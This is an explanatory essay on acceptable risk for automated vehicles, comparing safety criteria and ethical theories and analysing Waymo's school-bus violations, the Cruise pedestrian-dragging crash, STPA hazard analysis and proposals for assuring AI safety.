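Even if everyone who develops, operates and regulates automated cars does their job well, the cars will kill some people. Somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable and who may be exposed to it. Engineers have several criteria for this decision, and each rests on a moral assumption about what people who create a risk owe to those who bear it.

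### Four criteria for "safe enough"

British law requires employers to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its definition from a 1949 court case. An employer must adopt a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Unlike the Hand formula, ALARP can therefore require a precaution that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but it allows a greater disproportion when the risk is large.

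HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies this rule to risks between two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and those below the lower one are broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, HSE has traditionally set the limits at a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million risk of death per year. ALARP rests on the moral premise that whoever creates a risk must justify any part of it that they could have removed.

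French railway engineers use a simpler criterion, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, meaning that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. Koopman (2023) notes in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* that for a driverless car, the existing system is the human driver. The criterion assumes that society has accepted the present level of risk. That is doubtful for roads, where people may tolerate the deaths only because they have had no alternative.

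Minimum endogenous mortality, another railway criterion, limits the risk to each person. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, given in the European standard EN 50126 as 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Its premise is that everyone is entitled to a limit on the danger from any one technology, however much other people benefit from it.

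The principle of positive risk balance comes from an ethics commission that reported to the German government in 2017. The commission held that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, and that society can then accept the remaining risks that technology cannot avoid. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), positive risk balance has become the German car industry's main guide to acceptable safety. Under this principle, a death prevented in one group offsets a death caused in another. The commission did not accept all such trade-offs, since it also wanted to minimise risks to vulnerable road users and rejected sacrificing a bystander to save a car's passengers.

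### The cost of waiting

The best argument for counting total harm is that delay also kills people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which do 80% of driving after only 30 years but save just 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves found no future in which waiting saved more lives in the long run.

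Little of this difference can come from the early cars being 10% safer. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and if these cars had done a tenth of the driving that year, they would have prevented about 370 deaths. People replace their cars slowly, so most of the gain comes from having many automated cars on the road by the time the software is very good.

The model also assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are in use. Kalra and Groves found that waiting causes few additional deaths if the cars can improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's record makes it look more plausible, because the company achieved its low crash rates with 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. If small fleets can make cars this much safer, regulators can require more than a 10% improvement without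 causing as many deaths as the model predicts.

Regulators would also struggle to apply a 10% threshold, because confirming such a small improvement in the death rate would take billions of miles of driving. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the study.

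### What each exposed person is owed

Some philosophers object to adding up gains and losses across different people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, each person may object on her own behalf, but many small objections do not add up to one large one. In Scanlon's example, an accident at a television station traps a man, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him immediately however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

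Applying this to risk is harder. Air travel will almost certainly kill someone on the ground eventually, and no passenger's convenience compares to that person's life. If only the final outcome counted, society would have to give up flying. Scanlon answered that a low probability of harm does not weaken the victim's complaint, but it does affect how much care people have to take.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposed instead judging a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die. Once the outcome is known, those 1,000 have a much stronger complaint than a child with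 a paralysed leg. But the second vaccine may be the better choice for every child beforehand, so doctors can justify it to each of them. If the doctors already knew which 1,000 children it would fail to protect, they could not justify it to those children in this way.

In 2003 Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposed a stricter condition, that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Two drivers who endanger each other can both benefit from being allowed to drive, but someone who never uses a car gets much less from the arrangement.

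When assessors judge risks beforehand, the risk they assign to a person depends on how much they know about her. This weakness matters for learned components because a detector might be safe for the average resident but dangerous for a wheelchair user who crosses a particular street at night. Developers who never tested it on wheelchairs could honestly quote her the average risk, so their ignorance would make the system easier to justify. To prevent this, assessors would have to judge her risk by what a proper investigation would have found.

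### An example with 40 fewer deaths

Suppose a city of a million people replaces all its human-driven cars with automated ones. Road deaths fall from 100 a year to 60, but pedestrian deaths rise from 15 to 25. The figures are invented, but the starting rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 people is close to the American average.

If all residents ride the same amount and walk the same amount as each other, everyone's annual risk of death falls from 100 to 60 in a million, so nobody has reason to object beforehand. But suppose 200,000 residents never travel by car, and everybody faces the same risk while walking.

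| Residents | Annual risk with human drivers | Annual risk with automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 who ride and walk | 121 in a million | 69 in a million |
| 200,000 who only walk | 15 in a million | 25 in a million |

People who only walk are now worse off, but on Frick's approach we must weigh their complaint against those of people who would lose from the alternative. Automated cars raise a walker's risk by 10 in a million, while keeping human drivers would leave a rider's risk over 50 in a million higher than it would be with automated cars. Comparing the two individually therefore still favours automated cars.

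A third option changes the result. Suppose that if the cars passed parked vehicles more slowly, pedestrian deaths would return to 15 and total deaths would be 50. This would cost £30 million a year, mostly in passengers' time, or less than £40 per rider. Refusing to slow the cars would then expose pedestrians to extra danger to save each rider a small amount of time, which is much harder to justify to the pedestrians.

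If a life is worth £2 million, preventing ten deaths is worth £20 million. The slower speed would cost one and a half times that, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, that cost is probably not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the city would have to adopt the slower speed.

| Criterion | Does the faster automated fleet pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Probably not | A reasonably practicable precaution is available |
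| At least as good as the existing system | Yes | 60 deaths are fewer than 100 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | No | Everyone's risk exceeds 10 in a million, as it did with human drivers |
| Positive risk balance | Yes | There are 40 fewer deaths |
| Frick's comparison beforehand | Yes against human drivers, no against slower cars | The strongest individual complaint changes with the alternative |
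| Hansson's condition | Doubtful | People who only walk face more danger and may gain nothing |
| No group of road users worse off | No | Pedestrian deaths rise by two thirds |

The last criterion comes from a 2020 report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen cite. Minimum endogenous mortality has the strangest result, because applying it strictly would forbid both the automated cars and the more dangerous traffic they replace.

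Judging the outcome afterwards helps the pedestrians less than one might expect. Some people die under either system, so the worst complaints against each are equally serious. Scanlon accepts that we can choose between equally serious harms by counting the people harmed, so the system that causes 60 deaths is better than the one that causes 100. But the pedestrians' families could still object that the city had a safer option and did not take it.

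### Koopman and Widen's conditions

Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. They want an automated car to meet six conditions at the same time:

- it causes less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions and comparable vehicles
- it does not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups
- it hardly ever drives negligently, and it drives defensively around other people's mistakes
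- its makers follow the industry's safety standards
- no particular behaviour carries an unreasonable risk
- its makers deal with ethical concerns such as transparency, accountability and fairness

Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds sustainable public trust as a seventh.

The comparison with similar vehicles is meant to expose what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts a car's crashes from 100 to 70, and driving software then raises them to 80. The car still crashes less often than older cars without automatic braking, but its owner would be safer with the software off. Koopman and Widen cite a study in which Noah Goodall estimated that the crash rate was 11% higher with one automated feature on than off.

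Koopman and Widen base their condition on negligence on how courts judge people. A driver who gets drunk and runs a red light is guilty even after 40 years of safe driving. They reason likewise that halving the number of deaths does not excuse a fleet's negligent driving. They also want companies to count crashes for which another driver was mainly to blame.

One objection is that requiring all six conditions could block a system that would save lives. A developer with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition would have only a 26% chance of meeting them all. In the invented city, waiting six months for the slower-passing software would lead to 20 more deaths overall than starting at once and adding the software six months later. However, five more pedestrians would die if the city started at once.

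Koopman and Widen do not rank their conditions or explain what to do when meeting one of them would lead to more deaths. The objection is strongest when a developer cannot remove the extra danger to pedestrians, because the city would then have to forgo saving 40 lives a year to avoid it. The objection is much weaker when the developer could remove the danger but finds this inconvenient. Regulators can reduce the conflict by first allowing the cars only on roads with few pedestrians, or by granting approval that expires unless the developer fixes the problem.

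### How safe the public wants machines to be

Much of Koopman and Widen's argument is a prediction that the public will not accept cars that reduce deaths but fail the other conditions. Surveys suggest that many people want more than a small improvement. In a study published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them as readily. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about one-hundredth of the current risk from traffic.

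Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three experiments with 4,566 participants. They identified two causes, distrust of algorithms and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she is three times as safe as the average driver will consider a self-driving car that is twice as safe as average more dangerous than her own driving.

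Koopman also arrived at a factor of 100, for different reasons. According to a student's notes on his 2023 talk, he wanted a factor of ten to allow for uncertainty about the cars' performance and another factor of ten in case the cars redistribute risk between groups. Both are rough safety margins rather than calculated values.

The surveys are a poor basis for a legal threshold. In the invented city, a factor of 100 would mean rejecting any fleet that caused more than one death a year, while human drivers continued to kill 100 people a year. People also find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and they may feel differently once they have used the cars. Passengers can overcome their doubts by trying a ride, but their satisfaction is little evidence of what pedestrians would accept. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* notes that people are far less tolerant of risks that others impose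 on them than of those they choose. The public is also more concerned when children are among those exposed, or when some people bear the risks while others receive the benefits.

### School buses in Austin

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped for pupils with their red lights flashing.

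In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's software included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way.

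Waymo installed a fix in November. In December its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and decided to recall the software. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but The Straits Times reports that one car in Austin moved off while a pupil was crossing the street.

By late November, the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars for illegally passing school buses, and it wanted the company to stop operating when pupils were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The company believed its updated cars were better than human drivers at stopping for buses, but the district had recorded five more violations in November after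 Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January, in which an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

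Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars had been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the school-bus rule, while Waymo claimed they were better. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and Waymo has not published its figure. Koopman adds that a person who broke the rule dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, which is as much as some 8,000 American drivers. But all the cars had the same software, so one fault could endanger children wherever the fleet operated.

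Waymo could have defended its refusal to pause by counting total harm. Suppose its cars drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during school-bus hours, and human drivers would have made all those trips instead. Given the difference in crash rates that Waymo reports, a pause would have caused about one extra injury crash every six or seven weeks and prevented about eight illegal passes in that time. If the calculation counted only injury crashes, about one pass in eight would have had to hurt somebody for the pause to be worthwhile. Giving more weight to a child's death would lower that threshold, but the 24 recorded violations caused no injuries.

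The calculation leaves out the reason for the duty to stop. Children cross in front of a stopped bus because they have learned that traffic will wait, so a car that drives on exposes them to a danger they had good reason not to expect. A child who is nearly hit gains nothing from an adult's safer journey across town, which is hard to reconcile with Hansson's condition.

Waymo also had options other than a complete pause. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the buses' online tracking data to avoid them. Avoiding the buses would have kept most of the benefit to passengers while greatly reducing the danger to children. A company that claimed these measures were impracticable would have to explain why, and could not do so by citing its average crash rate.

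### Who consents to a test on public roads

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but children at a bus stop did not choose to share the road with it, and their parents could not realistically keep them off the streets. Koopman argued in his talk that developers must not increase the danger to such people just to get the technology on the road sooner.

Patients in a trial of the AI Clinician, or relatives acting for them, would normally have to consent. A city cannot ask everyone who might cross a road near a test car, and if it did, one refusal would end the test. US federal rules for emergency medical research offer a possible model. Researchers who want to test an emergency treatment on people too ill to consent must consult the local community and publish their plans and results. The treatment must also offer those patients some prospect of benefit, which many pedestrians near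 the car could not expect.

Elected governments can consent on the public's behalf, but the people exposed to the risk may have little say. A 2017 Texas law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin could not have ordered Waymo off its streets during school hours. Koopman and Widen question whether states should be able to override local limits such as a ban on testing in active school zones. They also object to testing prototypes in poor neighbourhoods, where victims are likely to receive less compensation. But a single set of state rules makes it easier to introduce a safer service, and a local veto could deny that service to people in the next district.

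Human drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking their permission, and society lets teenagers learn to drive on public roads. But a learner usually drives with an experienced driver, has to pass a test and can lose the licence afterwards. Koopman proposes a similar system of penalty points for driverless cars, which would force a fleet to stop or avoid certain situations after repeated dangerous violations. He also wants developers to publish their safety criteria in advance and involve the people affected in decisions about deployment.

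This only works if the public finds out when a car breaks the rules. Koopman points out that most of the reported school-bus violations came from Austin because its buses have cameras that photograph passing vehicles. In Atlanta, people had to notice the violations themselves.

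## Joining the methods across a system's life

The school-bus violations in Austin involved a faulty software update, a remote assistant's mistake and a fix that did not end the problem. A safety filter, a development standard and a liability rule would each deal with only part of this. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases, has a theory of accidents that covers the software, the staff, the company and its regulators together.

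### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, such as a corroded tank that bursts under pressure. They estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the results. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this approach misses accidents in which every part works as designed. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in a crosswind, so softly that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed shut, as they were designed to do in flight. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, increased the engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

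Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses the commands using a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. Driving software, pilots, airlines and regulators are all controllers in this sense. A regulator's commands include permits and recalls. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, often because one controller's process model is wrong. The pilots in Moscow, for example, thought the reversers would open.

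STAMP uses the feedback loop from control theory but not the equations. Nobody has an equation for how a regulator responds to a crash report, so an analyst cannot use STAMP to prove that a system stays in a safe set.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. He applies Leveson's ideas to a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry, and that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the vision system must either detect such lorries or operate only where its errors cannot be dangerous.

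### Finding unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis based on this theory, has four steps. Suppose a team is analysing how a driverless car pulls over after a collision.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury or death. It then lists the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst conditions, such as "the car moves while a person is underneath it". The team reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must not move while a person is underneath it".

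Next, the team draws the control structure. The software commands the brakes and steering, remote assistants can command the software, the company sets rules for both, and a regulator decides whether the company may operate. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The drawing may already reveal a controller that has to decide without the feedback it needs.

In the third step, the team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

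| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the command "pull over" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | After a minor bump, the car stays in a fast lane, where other traffic may hit it |
| The controller gives it | The car pulls over while a person is underneath it |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves before a remote assistant has seen the video |
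| The controller ends it too soon or continues it too long | The car stops halfway, across a cycle lane |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but a particular table can still be incomplete because the team has to think of the context, such as a person underneath the car. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, acknowledges that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

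Finally, the team looks for causes. Perhaps no sensor can detect what is under the car, or the software misclassifies the collision. The software might also command a stop that the brakes fail to carry out. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because beginners get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They developed the method and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops, so independent trials would be more convincing. A longer list of scenarios helps only if someone acts on it. STPA is a worst-case analysis and assigns no probabilities, so the team needs test results and crash records to decide which scenarios matter most.

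Engineers can also apply STPA to the safeguards themselves. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a neural-network controller together with its safety filter, and covers both unsafe commands and unsafe feedback.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stood at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from technical investigators. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against her signal, passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic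 blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It is now doing about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
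| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi had sped up while the pedestrian was in its lane because a learned component predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. From 4.8 seconds before the impact, the robotaxi's predictions were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

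The robotaxi's front bumper hit her, but the car's body hid much of her from its lidar, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car then began to pull out of traffic, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither identified nor tracked them. Wheel slip eventually triggered a stop, without which the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of accident Leveson's theory is meant to explain.

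The human controllers also lacked feedback or failed to pass it on. Remote-assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds and saw the woman on the car's bonnet, but the car was already pulling over. Cruise first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to change this to major. Its crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged her until 3:45 the next morning. Staff did not follow Cruise's written procedure for such a crisis because it was "too manually intensive". They concentrated on correcting news reports that they thought were unfair.

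By the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. City officials watched and discussed the full video. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintains that Cruise did not tell it about the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel partly blamed a poor internet connection during the video. NHTSA received the full video but did not see it during its meeting, and Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended at the impact.

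For three weeks, Cruise continued to operate cars that could respond to a collision in the same way, until the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the company paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive resigned. On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and filed a report that included the dragging.

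According to Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

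### Which safeguards could have helped

| Failure | Safety filter | Standard | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up towards a pedestrian on a crossing | Yes, if it enforced traffic law | Scenario analysis under ISO 21448 might have found it | Evidence of negligent driving |
| Braking late | Partly | Tests could have required a faster response | Disputed, because the Nissan threw her into the lane |
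| Moving with a person underneath | Only with a special rule for collisions | A good hazard analysis could have found it | A strong claim, but only after the injury |
| Leaving the dragging out of reports | No | A reporting procedure, if staff followed it | Penalties for false reports |

A filter based only on distances would have let the robotaxi accelerate, because the woman was out of its lane before it reached her. A filter that also enforced California law might have prevented this, because drivers there must take due care when approaching someone on a crossing and must slow down or take other action as necessary to protect that person.

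We can estimate the effect of earlier braking using the half-second delay and 7 m/s² deceleration used for the residential street. If a filter had reacted when the woman entered the robotaxi's lane, the car would have hit her at about 13 mph instead of 18.6. The technical investigators thought that this car could have avoided her by braking at that moment, which implies a delay shorter than half a second. A filter that reacted when the Nissan hit her would have stopped the car in about 1.6 seconds, before she entered its lane. But someone would have had to decide in advance that the car should brake for a collision in the next lane.

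The pull-over is harder for an ordinary filter to prevent, because both a stationary car and slow movement into empty space count as safe. The filter would need to keep a record of the collision and, after the car hits a person or an unidentified object, hold it still until a human confirms where everyone is. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes a similar suggestion. The contractors had seen the woman on the bonnet, so they would probably have kept the car where it was. But a remote assistant can be wrong, as in the Austin school-bus case, and the rule would leave more cars blocking traffic. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests that this could have influenced its decision to make its cars move off so quickly.

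Liability law would have been most useful in dealing with the dragging. The technical investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Under Widen and Koopman's computer-driver rule, that comparison could establish negligence without analysing the network. The woman reportedly received a settlement of more than $8 million. The threat of liability could have prevented the dragging only if Cruise had foreseen something like it. Cruise staff later used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have kept track of her.

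### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but the software, the streets and the people around it keep changing. The UL 4600 standard therefore requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and consists of a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have evidence that the claim is false and must re-examine it.

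Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the software loses track of a nearby pedestrian no more than once in 1,000 encounters. A fleet that passes 20,000 pedestrians a week should then average at most 20 lapses a week. If engineers find 45 in one week's recordings, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the probability of 45 or more independent lapses is about one in a million when the average is 20. The developers can then act before anyone is hurt.

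Crash counts would have been slow to reveal Cruise's problem. In its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about 5 million driverless miles. A count of the times the software lost track of a pedestrian, or a car moved after a collision before a human had checked, could have given a warning much sooner. Engineers would still have had to think of measuring these lapses and find them in the recordings, which is difficult if the same software that drove the cars does the searching.

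Incident reports reveal dangers that nobody chose to measure. Their weakness is that the company involved usually writes them, as Cruise's reports to NHTSA show. The Austin buses' cameras and the San Francisco fire department's log of robotaxi incidents were valuable because they did not depend on the robotaxi companies. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States also have a reason to report their own mistakes. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

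A recall corrects cars already on the road, and for a software fault the correction can be an over-the-air update that reaches a whole fleet within days. But the recall ends the danger only if the update works, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after their recall. An indicator attached to the claim "our cars stop for school buses" would have shown that claim to be false after the first new violation.

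Medical regulators can approve some updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

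A plan for software that predicts sepsis might let the manufacturer retrain it on records from new hospitals. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 85% of cases in each age group when tested on records the developers had not seen. It would not let the manufacturer add drug dose recommendations, because that would change the device's purpose. The AI Clinician would be a poor candidate for such a plan, since doctors do not agree on the right doses to test it against.

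American carmakers do not need federal approval before releasing new driving software. A similar plan for cars could list the tests that every update must pass. It might have stopped Waymo's August 2025 update, but only if somebody had realised that changing how the software predicts other road users could affect how the car behaves near a school bus. A hazard analysis that traces commands and feedback between components is one way to find such connections.

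### Four proposals for a common framework

Koopman and Widen want to redefine safety. They would call a system acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, which can include limits on risk, legal duties and fairness between groups. Losses can include harm to society, such as delaying a fire engine, and they count no matter who was to blame. This would have ruled out treating the Cruise crash as mainly the Nissan driver's problem. They also drop "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because an autonomous car must respond acceptably even when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

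Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion, and the definitions do not settle what to do when constraints conflict. For example, keeping a robotaxi still after a collision protects a person underneath it, but moving it out of the road may protect other people.

In 2023, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed an ethics assurance argument, which extends the safety case to cover whether using a system in a given setting is ethically acceptable. Developers must show that the system brings benefits, that its remaining risks are tolerable and that it does not restrict people's autonomy too much. They must then argue that these benefits, risks and restrictions are fairly distributed among everyone affected. For a robotaxi service, they would have to compare what passengers gain with what pedestrians risk, rather than only add up the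 deaths. The worked example by Porter and colleagues, a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre, shows that such an argument can be written but not that it would change a real decision. The people affected might also disagree about what is fair.

Ullrich and colleagues start from the mathematics. Control engineers define stability for systems that change over time, while some AI researchers use the word for a model that keeps working when its data change. In their "data control" approach, Ullrich and colleagues want general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity that engineers can adapt to different kinds of AI system.

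The distinction matters because some learned systems feed their own outputs back in. A pedestrian detector may process each picture separately, so an error in one need not affect the next. A world model predicts one step from the last. If each step multiplies the error by g, the error after n steps is

eₙ = gⁿe₀

If g is 0.9, an error shrinks to about half a percent of its original size after 50 steps, but if g is 1.1, it grows to about 117 times its original size. A test that checks only single predictions could miss this difference. The formula is a simplification, and in a large network, g would vary from one situation to another. Ullrich and colleagues present a general framework and leave much of the work of adapting it to particular systems for later.

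"Guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the most ambitious aim. It requires a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier should produce a proof, or at least a calculated limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

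Narrow versions of this already exist. Pek and colleagues' test car had a model of what other road users could legally do, a specification that forbade collisions, and a program that checked each planned movement. Neural-network verifiers are another example, though some returned wrong results in the latest competition. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a related programme, Safeguarded AI. These efforts are still far from guaranteeing the safety of a car in city traffic.

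The world model is the hardest part to justify. A model that left out people thrown from neighbouring lanes could have supported a valid proof that Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a guarantee is only as good as its model and let the model include uncertainty, but someone still has to show that the uncertainty is wide enough.

| Proposal | Inputs | Output | Trial so far | Weakest assumption |
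|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as meeting constraints | Legal, ethical and engineering constraints | A safety case that covers all of them | Past incidents used as examples | The constraints can all be met together |
| Ethics assurance argument | Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group | An argument that using the system is fair | A hypothetical robotaxi service | People can agree on what is fair |
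| Data control | A description of the data and the type of AI system | General definitions to guide analysis | A conceptual framework | Engineers can turn general definitions into useful measurements |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A world model, a specification and a verifier | A proof or a limit on the probability of harm | Narrow systems with some of the same parts | The world model includes everything that matters |

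The proposals are compatible because each produces something the others need. For example, a verifier needs constraints to check, and an ethics argument needs estimates of risk.

### Does joining the methods only add paperwork?

A company that adopted all these methods would have to write a hazard analysis, a safety case, an ethics argument, a list of indicators and a change plan. The Nimrod safety case shows that people can spend years on such documents and still miss a fatal danger. Koopman and Widen themselves warn that companies focused on compliance will read a standard's definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. Cruise's unused crisis procedure suggests that a longer procedure can make matters worse if staff abandon it when they are busy.

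More documents can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a demanding pedestrian test favours the claim that a car is safe by 19 to 1. If four documents cite that test, the ratio is still 19 to 1. A reviewer who mistook them for four independent results would multiply the ratios and get about 130,000 to 1.

Combining the methods adds evidence when one of them leads to an observation nobody would otherwise have made. An STPA team that wrote down "the car pulls over while a person is underneath it" could ask engineers to put a dummy under a robotaxi and see whether the car moved. If it did, the team could add the rule about staying still to the safety filter and use the number of violations as a safety performance indicator. The ethics argument would be useful only if people disagreed about how much blocked traffic to accept.

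Developers could therefore limit paperwork by requiring every document to name a result that would prove it wrong and a person who would act on that result, and by dropping any document that named neither. A small firm could begin with only its most serious hazards.

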